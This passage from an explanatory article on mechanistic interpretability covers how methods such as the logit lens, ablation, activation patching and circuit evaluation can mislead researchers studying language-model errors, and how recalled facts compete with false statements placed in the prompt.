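The subtraction cancels any general preference. If the lens scores "yes" 2 points higher in both contexts, those 2 points drop out. Deng then looks for layers, between 25 and 90 percent of the way through the model, where this quantity has the opposite sign from its final value. The paper calls this a wrong-dip.

All the models ended up preferring the right answer on at least 97 percent of the pairs, but their middle layers often leaned towards the wrong one first. To check that the logit lens hadn't produced this effect, Deng copied middle-layer states into a neutral prompt and let the model continue from there. The copied states pushed the output towards the wrong answer, though how strongly depended on the model. Llama's dip towards the wrong answer measured 0.72 with the logit lens but only 0.023 with copied states,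 so the lens produced nearly all of the apparent dip.

The dip shrank under a tuned lens trained on the same kind of sentences, but returned under one trained on general text. Deng attributes this to the first lens having learned the pattern itself and so anticipating the output, as one would expect from training on final outputs.

Deng also removed the contributions of the last 15 percent of layers. In a model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy on the negation pairs fell only from 98 to 95 percent. Among the third of pairs with the deepest dips, the answer changed for 11 percent, compared with none among the third with the shallowest. On pairs about who did what to whom, the figures were 29 and 3 percent. The last layers therefore correct some wrong leads, but most of the answers had recovered before these layers.

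This makes an early lead hard to interpret. The middle state may be unfinished, for example because the model has processed the main words of a sentence but not yet the "not". If the correct answer leads in the middle layers and the wrong one leads at the end, failures alone don't show that the model had the answer and something overruled it. Deng's successful runs contain the same reversal with the answers exchanged, and nobody would say that those models "really" had the wrong answer.

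An answer can also have an early lead over its rival when both are very unlikely. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) reports that in one counting model, the top token wasn't a number until layer 13 of 16. Before that layer, comparing "10" with "8" gives weak evidence of what the model would output. An early lead for A is better evidence of a mechanism for A if A also ranks near the top of the whole vocabulary, if copying the state elsewhere produces A, and if successful runs don't show similar reversals just as often.

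### Where the answers part and where the cause lies

Even a reliable lens shows only where a difference between the answers becomes visible. In the invented model, an early head that adds nothing to A or B might write the signal that makes head 2 add its 3.0 to B. The lens would not reveal the early head's role, yet removing that head would change D from −0.7 to +2.3, as removing head 2 would.

In Venkatesh's experiments, a model is given a word such as "apple" repeated with spaces in between and has to say how often it appears. For ten apples, Llama 3.2 3B answers "14". The lens shows "14" ahead at layer 22 and "10" ahead at layers 24 and 25. The MLP block in layer 26 then puts "14" back in front, and it stays ahead through the final layer.

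The effect of that block, which seems to cause the error, depends on what earlier layers pass to it. It favours the wrong answer by 1.75 points when spaces separate the words, but favours the right answer by 4.13 points when commas do, and the model then counts correctly. The leading number on entry to the block doesn't explain the change. For two wordings of the instruction, "10" led on entry to layer 26, but afterwards "14" led for one and "10" for the other. The two states must already have differed on entry, in directions that comparing the top numbers doesn't reveal.

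In the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, the MLP block in layer 14 changes the leading candidate from "12" to "8", which becomes the model's answer. Setting the block's output to zero never produced a correct count. With nine, ten or eleven words the model still answered "8", and with twelve or fifteen it switched to "16". With eight words, which it had previously counted correctly, it now answered "7". Venkatesh analysed only one prompt per condition, so these results don't show how often this happens.

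Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, tried a similar repair on more prompts. Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 2 27B both often give an even number when a list has an odd number of items. The researchers used the logit lens to pick a late MLP block, then halved its output and reversed its sign. In held-out tests, this corrected about 20 percent of Qwen's errors on odd-length lists but only 5.5 percent of Gemma's. In Qwen, the change also fixed 84 answers but broke 182, so it seems to have shifted which numbers the model favors rather than released a correct count.

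### Self-repair

An ablation may also fail because later components compensate for the one removed. McGrath and colleagues found this in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. When they replaced the output of attention layer 18 on one prompt with its output from unrelated prompts, attention layer 20 contributed more to the original answer, and some later MLP blocks suppressed that answer less.

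For most layers and most prompts, McGrath and colleagues found that removing a layer lowered the logit by less than the layer had directly contributed. One would expect the drop to be at least as large as that contribution, since the removal also deprives later layers of information.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single attention heads on ordinary text, using the formula

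self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to the right token's logit and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Researchers found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, especially in later layers, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token.

Some self-repair happens without any other head or MLP block changing its output. Removing a head often makes the final vector shorter, so normalisation enlarges all the remaining contributions. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this may account for around 30 percent of self-repair. This rescaling generally widens one answer's existing lead over another rather than reversing it, whereas a change in another component's output can widen or reverse the lead.

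In the invented model, suppose that a later head adds 1.8 to B when head 2 is removed. D rises to +0.5 instead of +2.3, so head 2 appears to have an effect of 1.2, although its direct contribution was 3.0. If the later head adds 2.5, D is −0.2 and B still wins, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that head 2 had little to do with the error.

Self-repair can also make a helpful component look harmful. Rushing and Nanda found cases in which removing a head that had supported the right token made that token *more* likely, because later components overcompensated. An improvement after an ablation therefore does not by itself show that the removed component favoured the wrong answer. Researchers also need to measure its direct contribution before the ablation and the contributions of later components afterwards.

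## Does comparing a right run with a wrong one create two mechanisms?

Removing components one at a time shows which parts of a model affect an answer. To find out what those parts do differently when the model is right, researchers often run it on an input it answers correctly and a similar one it gets wrong, then swap internal values between the runs. Much of the evidence for competing mechanisms comes from these comparisons. But because each comparison starts from two answers, it may appear to show two competing mechanisms even if the model has only one.

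### Swapping values between two runs

The method is activation patching applied to a contrast pair. For the iPhone example, one prompt could be "iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", which the model completes wrongly. The other would have "Apple" in place of "Google", and the model completes it correctly. Only one word differs, so each position in one prompt has a counterpart in the other.

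The researcher runs the model on both prompts, saves the output of every component, and records D, the logit of "Apple" minus the logit of "Google". The next step is to run the failing prompt again, but with one head's output replaced by the one saved from the successful run. Later layers compute as usual from the altered stream, and the researcher measures D again. Repeating this for every head and MLP block shows where a difference between the runs affects the answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, put the results on a common scale:

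patching effect = (D in the patched run − D in the failing run) / (D in the successful run − D in the failing run)

Suppose D is 3 in the successful run and −1 in the failing run, and patching one head in the failing run raises D to 1. The effect is 2/4, or 0.5, so the patch closes half the gap. An effect of zero means the patch left D unchanged, and a negative effect means it moved the model further from the right answer.

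Researchers can also copy values from the failing run into the successful one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two directions test different things. Copying a value from the successful run into the failing one tests whether that value is enough to restore the right answer, while the reverse tests whether the right answer depends on the value being replaced.

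If the right answer requires two heads to work together, restoring only one in the failing run leaves the output unchanged because the other is still wrong, but disrupting either one in the successful run breaks the answer. If each head can supply the answer by itself, restoring either one repairs the failing run, but disrupting only one in the successful run changes nothing because the other still works. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information was elsewhere. That conclusion would be wrong about both heads if they have to work together.

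Copying the output of a late-layer component from the successful run into the failed one may restore "Apple" without showing which earlier component made the difference, because the late component has already received everything that earlier layers computed.

Patching also detects only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Comparing these can reveal components that handle the two names, but not those that establish that the answer is a country, which do the same thing in both runs. Similarly, both prompts in the iPhone pair mention the iPhone, so a pathway that recalls its maker would behave much the same in both, and patching would mostly find components that copy a name from the first sentence. Finding the recall pathway would require a pair that changes the product instead.

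Zhang and Nanda show how much such choices matter, using GPT-2 small and sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Earlier research had identified three "name mover" heads that copy this name to the output. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", patching single heads detected at most one of the three. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost all versions of the method they tried detected all three.

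The choice of method can even change whether a component appears to help or hurt. Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of important words. When Zhang and Nanda did this, one first-layer head appeared to hurt GPT-2's performance on the name task, although other evidence indicates that it helps. The noise had largely wiped out the head's normal behaviour. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words with similar ones where possible, so that the model still processes the kind of text it normally does.

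They also recommend measuring D rather than the probability of the right answer. In one of their experiments, the right name had an average probability of only 3 percent in the corrupted run. A head that pushed this name down could therefore lower its average probability by at most 3 percentage points, and measuring probability failed to detect one head known to push it down.

Heimersheim and Nanda also trust D more than the alternatives, but warn that it can improve when a patch merely damages the model. The failing run usually gives the wrong answer a high score, so damage that only evens out the scores will lower that score and raise D, but not above zero. A researcher should therefore check that "Apple" ends up scoring higher than "Google", and that the score of "Apple" rises.

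### Two answers make two sides

Suppose that the researcher has avoided these problems and has a list of components that raise D and another of components that lower it. A sceptic can object that the method was bound to produce both lists:

1. The researcher picks two answers before looking inside the model.
2. The measure is signed. Support for one answer raises D, and support for the other lowers it.
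3. Every component that affects D therefore falls on one side or the other.
4. So unless all the components happen to pull the same way, two camps appear whatever the model does.

A program for scoring restaurant reviews illustrates the problem. It adds up a fixed weight for each word and calls the review favourable if the total is above zero. "Superb" counts for +3, "slow" for −2, "noisy" for −1.5 and "quiet" for +0.5, and other words count for zero. Someone who enjoyed the meal writes "Superb food, slow service, noisy room". The total is −0.5, so the program wrongly calls the review unfavourable. With "quiet" in place of "noisy", the total is 1.5 and the program correctly calls it favourable.

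The program has only one mechanism, which looks up weights and adds them. An analysis of this pair would still correctly find that "superb" supports the right answer, that "slow" and "noisy" oppose it, and that patching the term for "noisy" repairs the error. Removing each side in turn doesn't reveal that both belong to the same mechanism. The total is 3 without "slow" and "noisy" and −3.5 without "superb", so each side determines the answer when the other is removed. Any group of terms chosen for its sign will pass this test, because numbers with the same sign always add up to a total with that sign.

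Plus and minus signs don't show whether two mechanisms are competing, because a model with two real pathways would produce the same two lists as a model without them. To tell the cases apart, researchers have to define each proposed mechanism by what it computes, then test that description on inputs they didn't use to develop it.

Testing a third answer, such as "Nokia", is useful. If a pathway copies names from the prompt, it should raise the score of "Nokia" when the false sentence names Nokia, and it should also copy names when the product or wording changes. A pathway that recalls the iPhone's maker should still raise the score of "Apple". We can't predict the result for Nokia from a list of components that favoured "Google" over "Apple" on one prompt. The test would also identify heads that only lower the score of "Google".

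Researchers should also be able to disable either pathway across many prompts while the other keeps working. This is much harder than removing all the negative terms from one sum, because a component's contribution can be positive on one prompt and negative on the next. It may be impossible for some pairs of pathways, since some heads seem to be used for both memory and context.

Weakening the copying pathway should also repair more errors than a control that only shifts the output. For the control, a researcher can add a constant to the logit of "Apple", sized so that it spoils as many correct answers as weakening the pathway does. If the control repairs just as many errors, the intervention is not evidence of a second mechanism.

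### A pathway that patching creates

Patching can also produce an effect through a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this happens when researchers patch a single direction in a component's activations instead of all the activations. They often find this direction by searching for one that changes the answer as intended.

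Makelov and colleagues explain the problem with a tiny network that outputs whatever number it receives. For an input x, its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and

output = 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3

Only unit 3 carries the number to the output. Unit 1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Unit 2 could affect the output but is always zero.

We can run the network on 1 and patch in values from a run on 5. Patching unit 3 changes the output from 1 to 5, as expected. Patching unit 1 or unit 2 alone doesn't change the output. But patching along the direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This patch turns on unit 2 because unit 1 differs between the two runs. Someone who saw only the output might conclude that the network stores its number along this direction.

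Large models have many dimensions in which this can happen. Each MLP block in GPT-2 small has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activations cannot affect the output. Makelov and colleagues searched the activations of one such block for a direction that carries the order of the two names in the "John and Mary" task. Patching this direction cut the right name's lead by 47 percent on average, but patching all of the block's activations, which include that direction, slightly increased the lead.

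To check for the illusion, they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the output and patched only what remained. The reduction fell from 47 to 13.5 percent. By contrast, patching a direction they found in the residual stream reduced the lead by 141 percent, so the model favoured the wrong name on average, and the reduction was still 127.5 percent after a similar check. They also had independent evidence about how the model uses this direction, so patching a direction can reveal a real part of the computation.

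A search for a direction that turns a wrong answer into a right one could mislead in the same way. The patch might work even if the failing run contained no suppressed pathway for the right answer, because the patch itself could have opened one. Makelov and colleagues show that the illusion can also affect fact editing, because a small change to a weight matrix can alter what a model outputs about a fact even if that matrix never stored it.

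### Circuits that are right when the model is wrong

Researchers often combine the components they find into a circuit, a small subnetwork proposed to explain a behaviour. They test it by ablating everything else and checking whether the circuit still performs the task. If the circuit captures how the model selects its answer, it should also make the same mistakes as the model.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested this on the "John and Mary" task in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. When they limited GPT-2 small to the two names in each prompt, it chose the wrong one on only 884 of 100,000 prompts. They compared the model's choices with those of a circuit of 26 attention heads that earlier researchers had mapped by hand, and with those of circuits from three automated methods. When they replaced everything outside each circuit with averages, the circuits matched 97.3 to 99.5 percent of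 the model's right answers but only 11.4 to 41.7 percent of its errors.

The hand-mapped circuit reproduced about 15 percent of GPT-2's errors. Because there are only two possible names, it must have given the right one on the other 85 percent or so. This could be competition, in which the circuit finds the right name and the rest of the model overrides it. It could also mean only that researchers have described the task well and left out whatever makes GPT-2 depart from it, since a circuit that always gave the right name would match every right answer and none of the errors.

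The gap might also arise because models tend to make errors when two answers have similar scores, and a small difference between the circuit and the model could easily reverse such a choice. Zhang and colleagues therefore matched each error with a correct answer that the model had preferred by almost the same margin, which was possible for 805 of the 884 errors. On the matched prompts, the hand-mapped circuit still agreed with 94.9 percent of the right answers and only 14.8 percent of the errors. The best automated circuit agreed with 81.9 percent of the right answers and 42.4 percent of the errors, so close scores explained some of its gap.

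Narrow margins mattered more in other tasks. On multiple-choice science questions, one circuit for Llama 3.1 8B reproduced 80 percent of the model's right answers but only 54.9 percent of its errors. It reproduced just 46.7 percent of the right answers with margins similar to those of the errors, so its apparent weakness on errors came from comparing close calls with easy questions. A circuit for completing Python documentation reproduced errors slightly more often than right answers, even before they were matched by margin.

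Zhang and colleagues searched for heads omitted from the hand-mapped circuit that would make it reproduce more errors without losing its right answers. They selected 63 additions, each a head acting at a particular position in the prompt. With these, the circuit reproduced 75.1 percent of the 225 errors on held-out prompts, up from 14.2 percent. Its agreement on right answers fell from 99.3 to 98.9 percent.

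They also tested whether the additions had merely made the circuit favour the repeated name, which is always the wrong answer in this task. They added a constant to that name's logit in the original circuit, sized so that the circuit agreed with the model's right answers as often as the extended circuit did. This reproduced only 20.4 percent of the errors. Random additions of a similar structure reproduced between 17 and 41 percent. The selected heads therefore carried information about which prompts the model would get wrong. Some of their other attempts failed this kind of test. When they replaced the omitted parts with values from prompts that the model got wrong, the circuit reproduced more errors, but a constant shift did at least as well.

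Zhang and colleagues then traced the 137 errors that the additions had recovered. For example, in "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the right answer is "Sara". Normally, S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name, "Courtney", so the name movers copy the other name. The omitted heads change this signal. When the researchers copied only the changed part of the signal into the original circuit's name movers, the circuit gave the model's wrong answer on 120 of the 137 prompts.

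Part of the change came from the object in the sentence. Replacing information from words like "bone" with information from "snack" restored the right answer on 107 of the 137 prompts. When the researchers held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those 107 corrections disappeared, so much of the object's influence passed through these heads. They found another route, in which some first-layer heads alter how the model represents the right name and make the name movers less likely to retrieve it. Making this change alone reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

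These results show a weakness in existing circuits, because a researcher who trusted the original 26 heads would expect the right answer on most of the prompts that GPT-2 gets wrong. They also support the broader project, because the missing causes were in particular heads, and intervening on those heads changed particular answers. However, the additions more than triple the size of the circuit, so the explanation is less compact.

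The traced errors don't fit the picture of two rival mechanisms very well. In most of them, the heads that normally copy the right name copy the wrong one because their input has changed. The error doesn't require a separate pathway that promotes "Courtney" more strongly than the usual pathway promotes "Sara". An account based only on logit differences could easily miss this, because some components would favour "Sara" and others "Courtney" whether or not a second pathway existed.

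### Scores that prefer the worse circuit

Ablating the rest of the model can also distort the test, because the remaining components receive inputs they would never normally get. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, examined this problem by comparing pairs of equal-sized circuits that automated methods had produced for four language-model tasks. It rated each circuit on a standard score, based on how closely the circuit's output probabilities match those of the intact model, and on how well the circuit reproduced the model's behaviour on new prompts. In 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit that reproduced the behaviour less well got the better standard score. The paper calls this an objective-level recovery gap, because a better search cannot help if the better circuit gets the worse score.

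The results depended heavily on what replaced the missing parts. In one task, a model has to complete a span of years with an end date later than the start. Geng and colleagues made equal-sized variants of a known circuit for this task and compared them in pairs. The worse variant got the better score in 4.4 percent of pairs when the replacements came from other prompts, but in 53.4 percent when they were zeros. With zeros, the wrongly preferred variants were on average about 26 percentage points less accurate.

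The team also took 100 cases in which the score persistently favoured the worse circuit, and restored some of the signals that the remaining components would have received in the intact model. The score then favoured the better circuit in 96 of them. Because the team selected these cases, the figure doesn't show how often altered inputs cause the problem in general. They also measured behaviour using circuits with parts replaced, so the results are only indirect evidence about the intact model.

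The same difficulty affects any test that silences one suspected mechanism to see whether another can produce the answer alone. If the second mechanism fails, it may lack the answer or be unable to work with the altered inputs. Trying several kinds of replacement helps distinguish these possibilities.

### Different circuits, same computation

Another way to look for competing mechanisms would be to compare a circuit extracted from prompts the model gets right with one extracted from prompts it gets wrong. A difference between the circuits doesn't establish that they are two mechanisms, as Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) show in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They used a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", later sees "A B C" again, and has to produce "D". They varied only how common the tokens were, from rare to frequent, and extracted circuits three times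 for each of five conditions in five models, for a total of 75 circuits.

The circuits had different connections, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. But connections found only with tokens of one frequency also helped with the others, and a core shared across most frequencies achieved at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. The researchers could also swap internal states between rare and common tokens without disrupting the copying. They call the apparent differences phantom specialisation and attribute them to redundant routes in the models, because an algorithm that removes connections one by one keeps only some of these routes, and small differences in the input can change which ones it keeps.

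Whether researchers notice this depends on how they test the circuit. If they keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, the test includes connections that the algorithm had rejected. In this study, doing so raised the apparent accuracy of some circuits by as much as 0.85, where 1 is perfect. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping only the selected connections and also testing each circuit under the other conditions. For failures, this would mean running the "error circuit" on prompts that the model gets right. If it works equally well there, the difference between the circuits is not evidence of a competing mechanism. But the study covers only one simple copying task, so differences between other circuits may still reflect different computations.

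Even a single set of inputs can support many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Because the network was small, they could check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that performed the task perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps.

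The number of explanations usually grew with the size of the network. It fell when a network learned several functions at once, but only up to about four functions. Networks this small are weak evidence of how many explanations would fit a language model, but Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why. In one larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

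An account with two rival pathways and an account with only one might therefore both fit a model's behaviour perfectly. Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues argued in a reply to Makelov and colleagues that their method remained useful because its explanations still allowed researchers to predict and control the model. That is a reasonable standard for repairing errors. But the claim that a model contained the right answer and something else outweighed it is about what happened inside the model, so it needs evidence that would differ if there were only one pathway.

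### Web pages instead of short templates

Most of these methods were developed on short sentences in which a researcher can change one word. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) tests them on a more realistic problem. The researchers had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, carry out tasks on live websites, and at each step they gave it a list of the actions available on the page. Of the 2,071 actions it chose, 32.6 percent weren't on the list. When asked to find a particular car, for example, it tried to type into a search box that the page didn't have.

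The researchers could not find natural contrast pairs, because right and wrong actions came from different pages, tasks and histories. They tried to make pairs by taking the valid action the model had chosen off the list, but the model then invented an action in only 38 percent of cases. After a single step, the two runs had also diverged too much to compare.

Patching confirmed that the list of actions influenced the model's choice, but didn't identify which property of the list led it to invent something. In about half of the valid steps, the model had already used the same page element and could recover it from its record of past actions. Corrupting the list didn't change its choice in those cases, so an explanation based on the list alone would have failed there.

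Changing particular components repaired few of the errors. The best combination strengthened the attention heads in one layer and halved the output of three MLP blocks, which fixed 8.9 percent of the invented actions and spoiled 2.4 percent of the valid ones. Steering fixed many more. Aghzal and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish valid from invented actions, then pushed the model's state along the direction the probe had learned. This fixed 85 percent of the invented actions and spoiled 7 percent of the valid ones.

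Much of that effect disappeared when the researchers presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a data format. The direction evidently reflected the prompt's format as well as whether the action existed. Steering along it can repair many errors in the original format, but that is little reason to think the model had chosen a valid action and a competing mechanism had overridden it.

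## Remembered facts against statements in the prompt

A false sentence in the prompt can change an answer that a model would otherwise get right. Such cases are well suited to studying competition, because researchers can describe the two mechanisms, recalling a fact and copying from the prompt, before they examine the model's internals.

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, looked for the competing mechanisms using capital cities. A typical prompt contains the sentence "The capital of Poland is London" and then asks for the capital of Poland. They paired each of 248 countries with the capitals of all the others, giving 62,992 prompts, and recorded whether the model answered with the city from training (Warsaw) or the city in the prompt (London).

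Most of their work used Pythia, a family of models whose training text is public, so they could count how often each country and city appeared in 210 million training documents. The more often a country appeared, the more likely the models were to give its real capital. Models also repeated an obscure city from the prompt, such as Palikir, more readily than a famous one such as Beijing. As model size increased, up to 2.8 billion parameters, models gave the real capital more often, first for the most frequently mentioned countries and then for rarer ones. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) describes a similar pattern when models read a document that contradicts what they learned. They accept the document's version more readily when the fact is obscure than when it is famous.

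This fits the idea of two pathways of varying strength. In D = r − w + b, frequent practice with a fact would raise r, much as practice at reading strengthens the word pathway in Cohen and colleagues' model of the Stroop task. But a model with a single mechanism that judges how believable a statement is could behave the same way, so Yu and colleagues also examined model internals.

### A head for capital cities

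They took 200 prompts, half of which Pythia 1.4B had answered with the real capital and half with the false one given in the prompt, and measured how much each of the model's 384 attention heads contributed to the logit difference between the two cities. One head in layer 15 stood out for favouring the real capital. They then multiplied the information this head carries by −0.7, a factor they had tuned on the 200 prompts, and ran the full set of prompts. Answers naming the city in the prompt rose from 26 to 86 percent (the paper's abstract gives 88), and answers naming the real capital fell from 43 to 4 percent. The frequency of the country and the city no longer affected which answer the model gave.

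Changing one head out of 384 had a very large effect. But the multiplier was negative, so the head counted against the city it used to support, instead of just having no effect. The result therefore doesn't show what the model would do if recall were absent.

The change also raised the number of answers beginning with "The capital of [country] is" from 7,961 to 57,440, more than 90 percent of all answers. The false sentence in the prompt begins with the same words, and 92 percent of the answers that began this way went on to name the false city, so the intervention may have worked largely by making the model repeat the whole sentence. About a third of the net increase in answers naming the false city came from answers that had previously named neither city, many of which had just repeated the country's name.

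Getting the model to name the real capital more often was harder. Strengthening the same head raised the share of real capitals only from 43 to about 50 percent. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention may not be enough, since other research links stored facts to the MLP blocks.

The head also seems to specialise in geography. Many of the tokens its weights can promote most strongly are names of places or nationalities, such as "Italy", "Naples" and "Brazilian". On CounterFact, a collection of facts about many subjects, the same intervention reduced both the true answers and the false ones from the prompt, and produced more answers that were neither. So the experiment found a component that matters for recalling capitals in one model, rather than a general mechanism for favouring remembered facts over the prompt.

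### Lowering "Google" without raising "Apple"

Ortu and colleagues drew on CounterFact for their iPhone prompts, so their facts cover a wider range. GPT-2 small gave the false answer a higher score than the true one on 96 percent of 10,000 prompts, and the much larger Pythia 6.9B did so on about 70 percent.

The logit lens at the last position of GPT-2 showed the logits of both answers rising from below 1 in the early layers to around 15 at the end. The two logits stayed close for the first five layers, then the logit for "Google" became larger. Most of its lead came from attention blocks, and within those from a few heads. Two heads supplied 75 percent of the lead added in layer 7, and two others supplied 65 percent of the lead added in layer 9. These heads take their information from the word "Google" in the first sentence, as expected of copying heads.

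Two heads instead favour the fact, by lowering the score of "Google". Ortu and colleagues label them L10H7 (layer 10, head 7) and L11H10 (layer 11, head 10). Other researchers have found that these heads suppress copying more generally in GPT-2 small.

Ortu and colleagues then strengthened these two heads by multiplying their attention weight on "Google" by five, which had produced more true answers than multiplying by 2, 10 or 100. This changed only two of 33,264 attention weights, but GPT-2 now gave the true answer on about 50 percent of prompts, up from 4 percent. In Pythia, changing three weights raised the share from 30 to 50 percent.

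Since the intervention only lowers "Google" further, it can restore the right answer only if something else in the model already supports that answer. This raises the question of whether recall was competing at all.

The experiment alone doesn't settle this. It compares only two tokens, so a third could score higher than both, and a scrambled preference between the two would also give about 50 percent. We also need to know which token ranked first in the whole vocabulary and whether the model knew these facts at all.

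### Repeating the experiment

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the study on GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* and confirmed its main findings. Among these are that a few specialised heads have a large effect, and that the heads favouring the fact work by making the copied word less likely.

They also found a problem with the prompts. Ortu and colleagues had intended to use only facts that the model completed correctly without the false sentence. GPT-2 small met this condition on only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, and Pythia on 9,137 of its 10,000. On the rest, the model's first choice was already wrong, so an error is weak evidence that copying overrode a known fact.

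Dotsinski and colleagues therefore built new sets of prompts that met the condition. They also kept only prompts for which the model's top prediction, with the false sentence present, was one of the two candidate answers. In a second format, they replaced the repeated sentence with a question: "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. What company developed iPhone? Answer:". They made sure the model could also answer these questions without the false sentence.

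They then strengthened the same two heads in GPT-2 by the same factor of five. They call this an ablation, but it amplifies the heads' effect instead of removing it. The counts below show the model's top prediction from its whole vocabulary. The "neither" column is zero before the change because of how they selected the prompts.

| Format | Two heads | True answer | False answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
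| Repeated sentence | Unchanged | 304 | 5,794 | 0 |
| Repeated sentence | Amplified | 2,722 | 3,177 | 199 |
| Question | Unchanged | 2,158 | 2,171 | 0 |
| Question | Amplified | 2,751 | 175 | 1,403 |

With the repeated sentence, amplifying the heads made GPT-2 give the false answer on about 2,600 fewer prompts and the true answer on about 2,400 more. The model was choosing among some 50,000 tokens, so the true answer would not have gained this much if amplification had only scrambled the model's preferences. On these prompts, something in GPT-2 was already supporting the true answer strongly enough to put it first once the false one dropped.

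The results were different in the question format. Amplifying the heads made the model give the false answer on about 2,000 fewer prompts, but it gave the true answer on only about 600 more, and on most of the others it produced something else. Dotsinski and colleagues report 94 percent true answers in this condition, but that figure excludes prompts where the model gave neither the true nor the false answer. Across all 4,329 prompts, 64 percent of answers were true. GPT-2 could answer all of these questions when nothing misled it, so its weights contained the facts. Perhaps recall was weak once the false sentence was present, or perhaps the amplified heads also disrupted whatever was supporting the right answer.

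Even when the model gave the right answer, it may not have recalled it. More than half of the original GPT-2 prompts concern vehicles or computers and electronics. Nearly all of these are about who makes a product, and the product's name usually starts with the maker's, as in "Nintendo DS Lite", "Honda Aviator" and "Microsoft Office 2007". A model can get "Nintendo" from such a prompt by copying. Dotsinski and colleagues sorted the results by subject and found that amplifying the heads made the true answer beat the false one most of the time in only three categories: vehicles, computers and electronics, and internet and telecoms.

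In many of these prompts, the competition may therefore be between two copied words. The iPhone example is unusual because "Apple" doesn't appear in the product's name. The overlap also casts doubt on another finding by Ortu and colleagues, that early layers hold the true answer at the position of the subject. Dotsinski and colleagues found no strong signal for the true answer at that position on prompts about arts and entertainment, where the subject rarely contains the answer.

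### Changing the wording

Turning the second sentence into a question raised GPT-2's share of true answers from 5 to 49.8 percent, without any change to the model's internals. That share is slightly higher than the one reached by amplifying the two heads with the repeated sentence. The two formats use somewhat different sets of facts, but such a large gap is consistent with the model mostly continuing a sentence it had just seen. An induction head has much more text to match when the second sentence repeats the first exactly.

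This is also some evidence against the possibility that the model was simply obeying the word "Redefine". The question comes after the same redefinition, so a model following the instruction should still have answered "Google". Dotsinski and colleagues also tried other opening words with the repeated sentence. "Fact Check" should favour the truth if it has any effect, but GPT-2 gave the true answer on only 3.4 percent of those prompts, compared with 5 percent for "Redefine" and 6.3 percent for "Validate". Copying therefore explains GPT-2 small's answers better than obedience does, though a larger model trained to follow instructions could behave differently.

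In Llama 3.1 8B, the logit lens showed almost no support for either answer in the first 15 layers, and about half of each answer's final logit appeared only in the last layer. One head in layer 27 clearly favoured the false answer, while support for the true one was spread over several heads. Switching off the layer-27 head, or multiplying the attention of the two most helpful heads by five, raised true answers only from 15 to 22 percent. The lens may have missed the heads that matter, or so many heads may matter that changing one or two has little effect. Later layers may also have compensated for the change.

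### Which answer is the mistake?

In the examples so far, the false sentence has caused the error, but whether a model should follow such a sentence depends on what the user wants. Jin and Harrasse recount in *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models* that the iPhone experiments grew out of a contest to find tasks that larger models do worse. One winning entry asked models to redefine pi as 500 and then give its first digit. The right answer is 5, but a model that recalls the usual value answers 3. The two suspected mechanisms are the same as in the iPhone prompts, but here recall causes the error.

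Many systems search a set of documents and add the relevant passages to the prompt, often because the documents are more recent than the model's training. The model should then usually rely on the passages, and some methods encourage this. Context-aware decoding, for example, amplifies the difference that the passages make to the model's predictions. But the search can return a passage that is wrong. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, study cases in which retrieved text dominates the answer even though it conflicts with what the model learned.

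Whether a model should rely on the prompt or on what it remembers can change within a single conversation. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who asks a model to summarise a newspaper opinion piece and then to criticise its argument. The model should stick to the article for the summary but draw on what it knows from elsewhere for the criticisms.

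An intervention that always favours memory would therefore correct some answers and make others wrong. To do well on both kinds of request, a model needs to adjust how much it relies on memory and on the prompt. Minder and colleagues looked for the part of the model that makes this adjustment.

### One control setting

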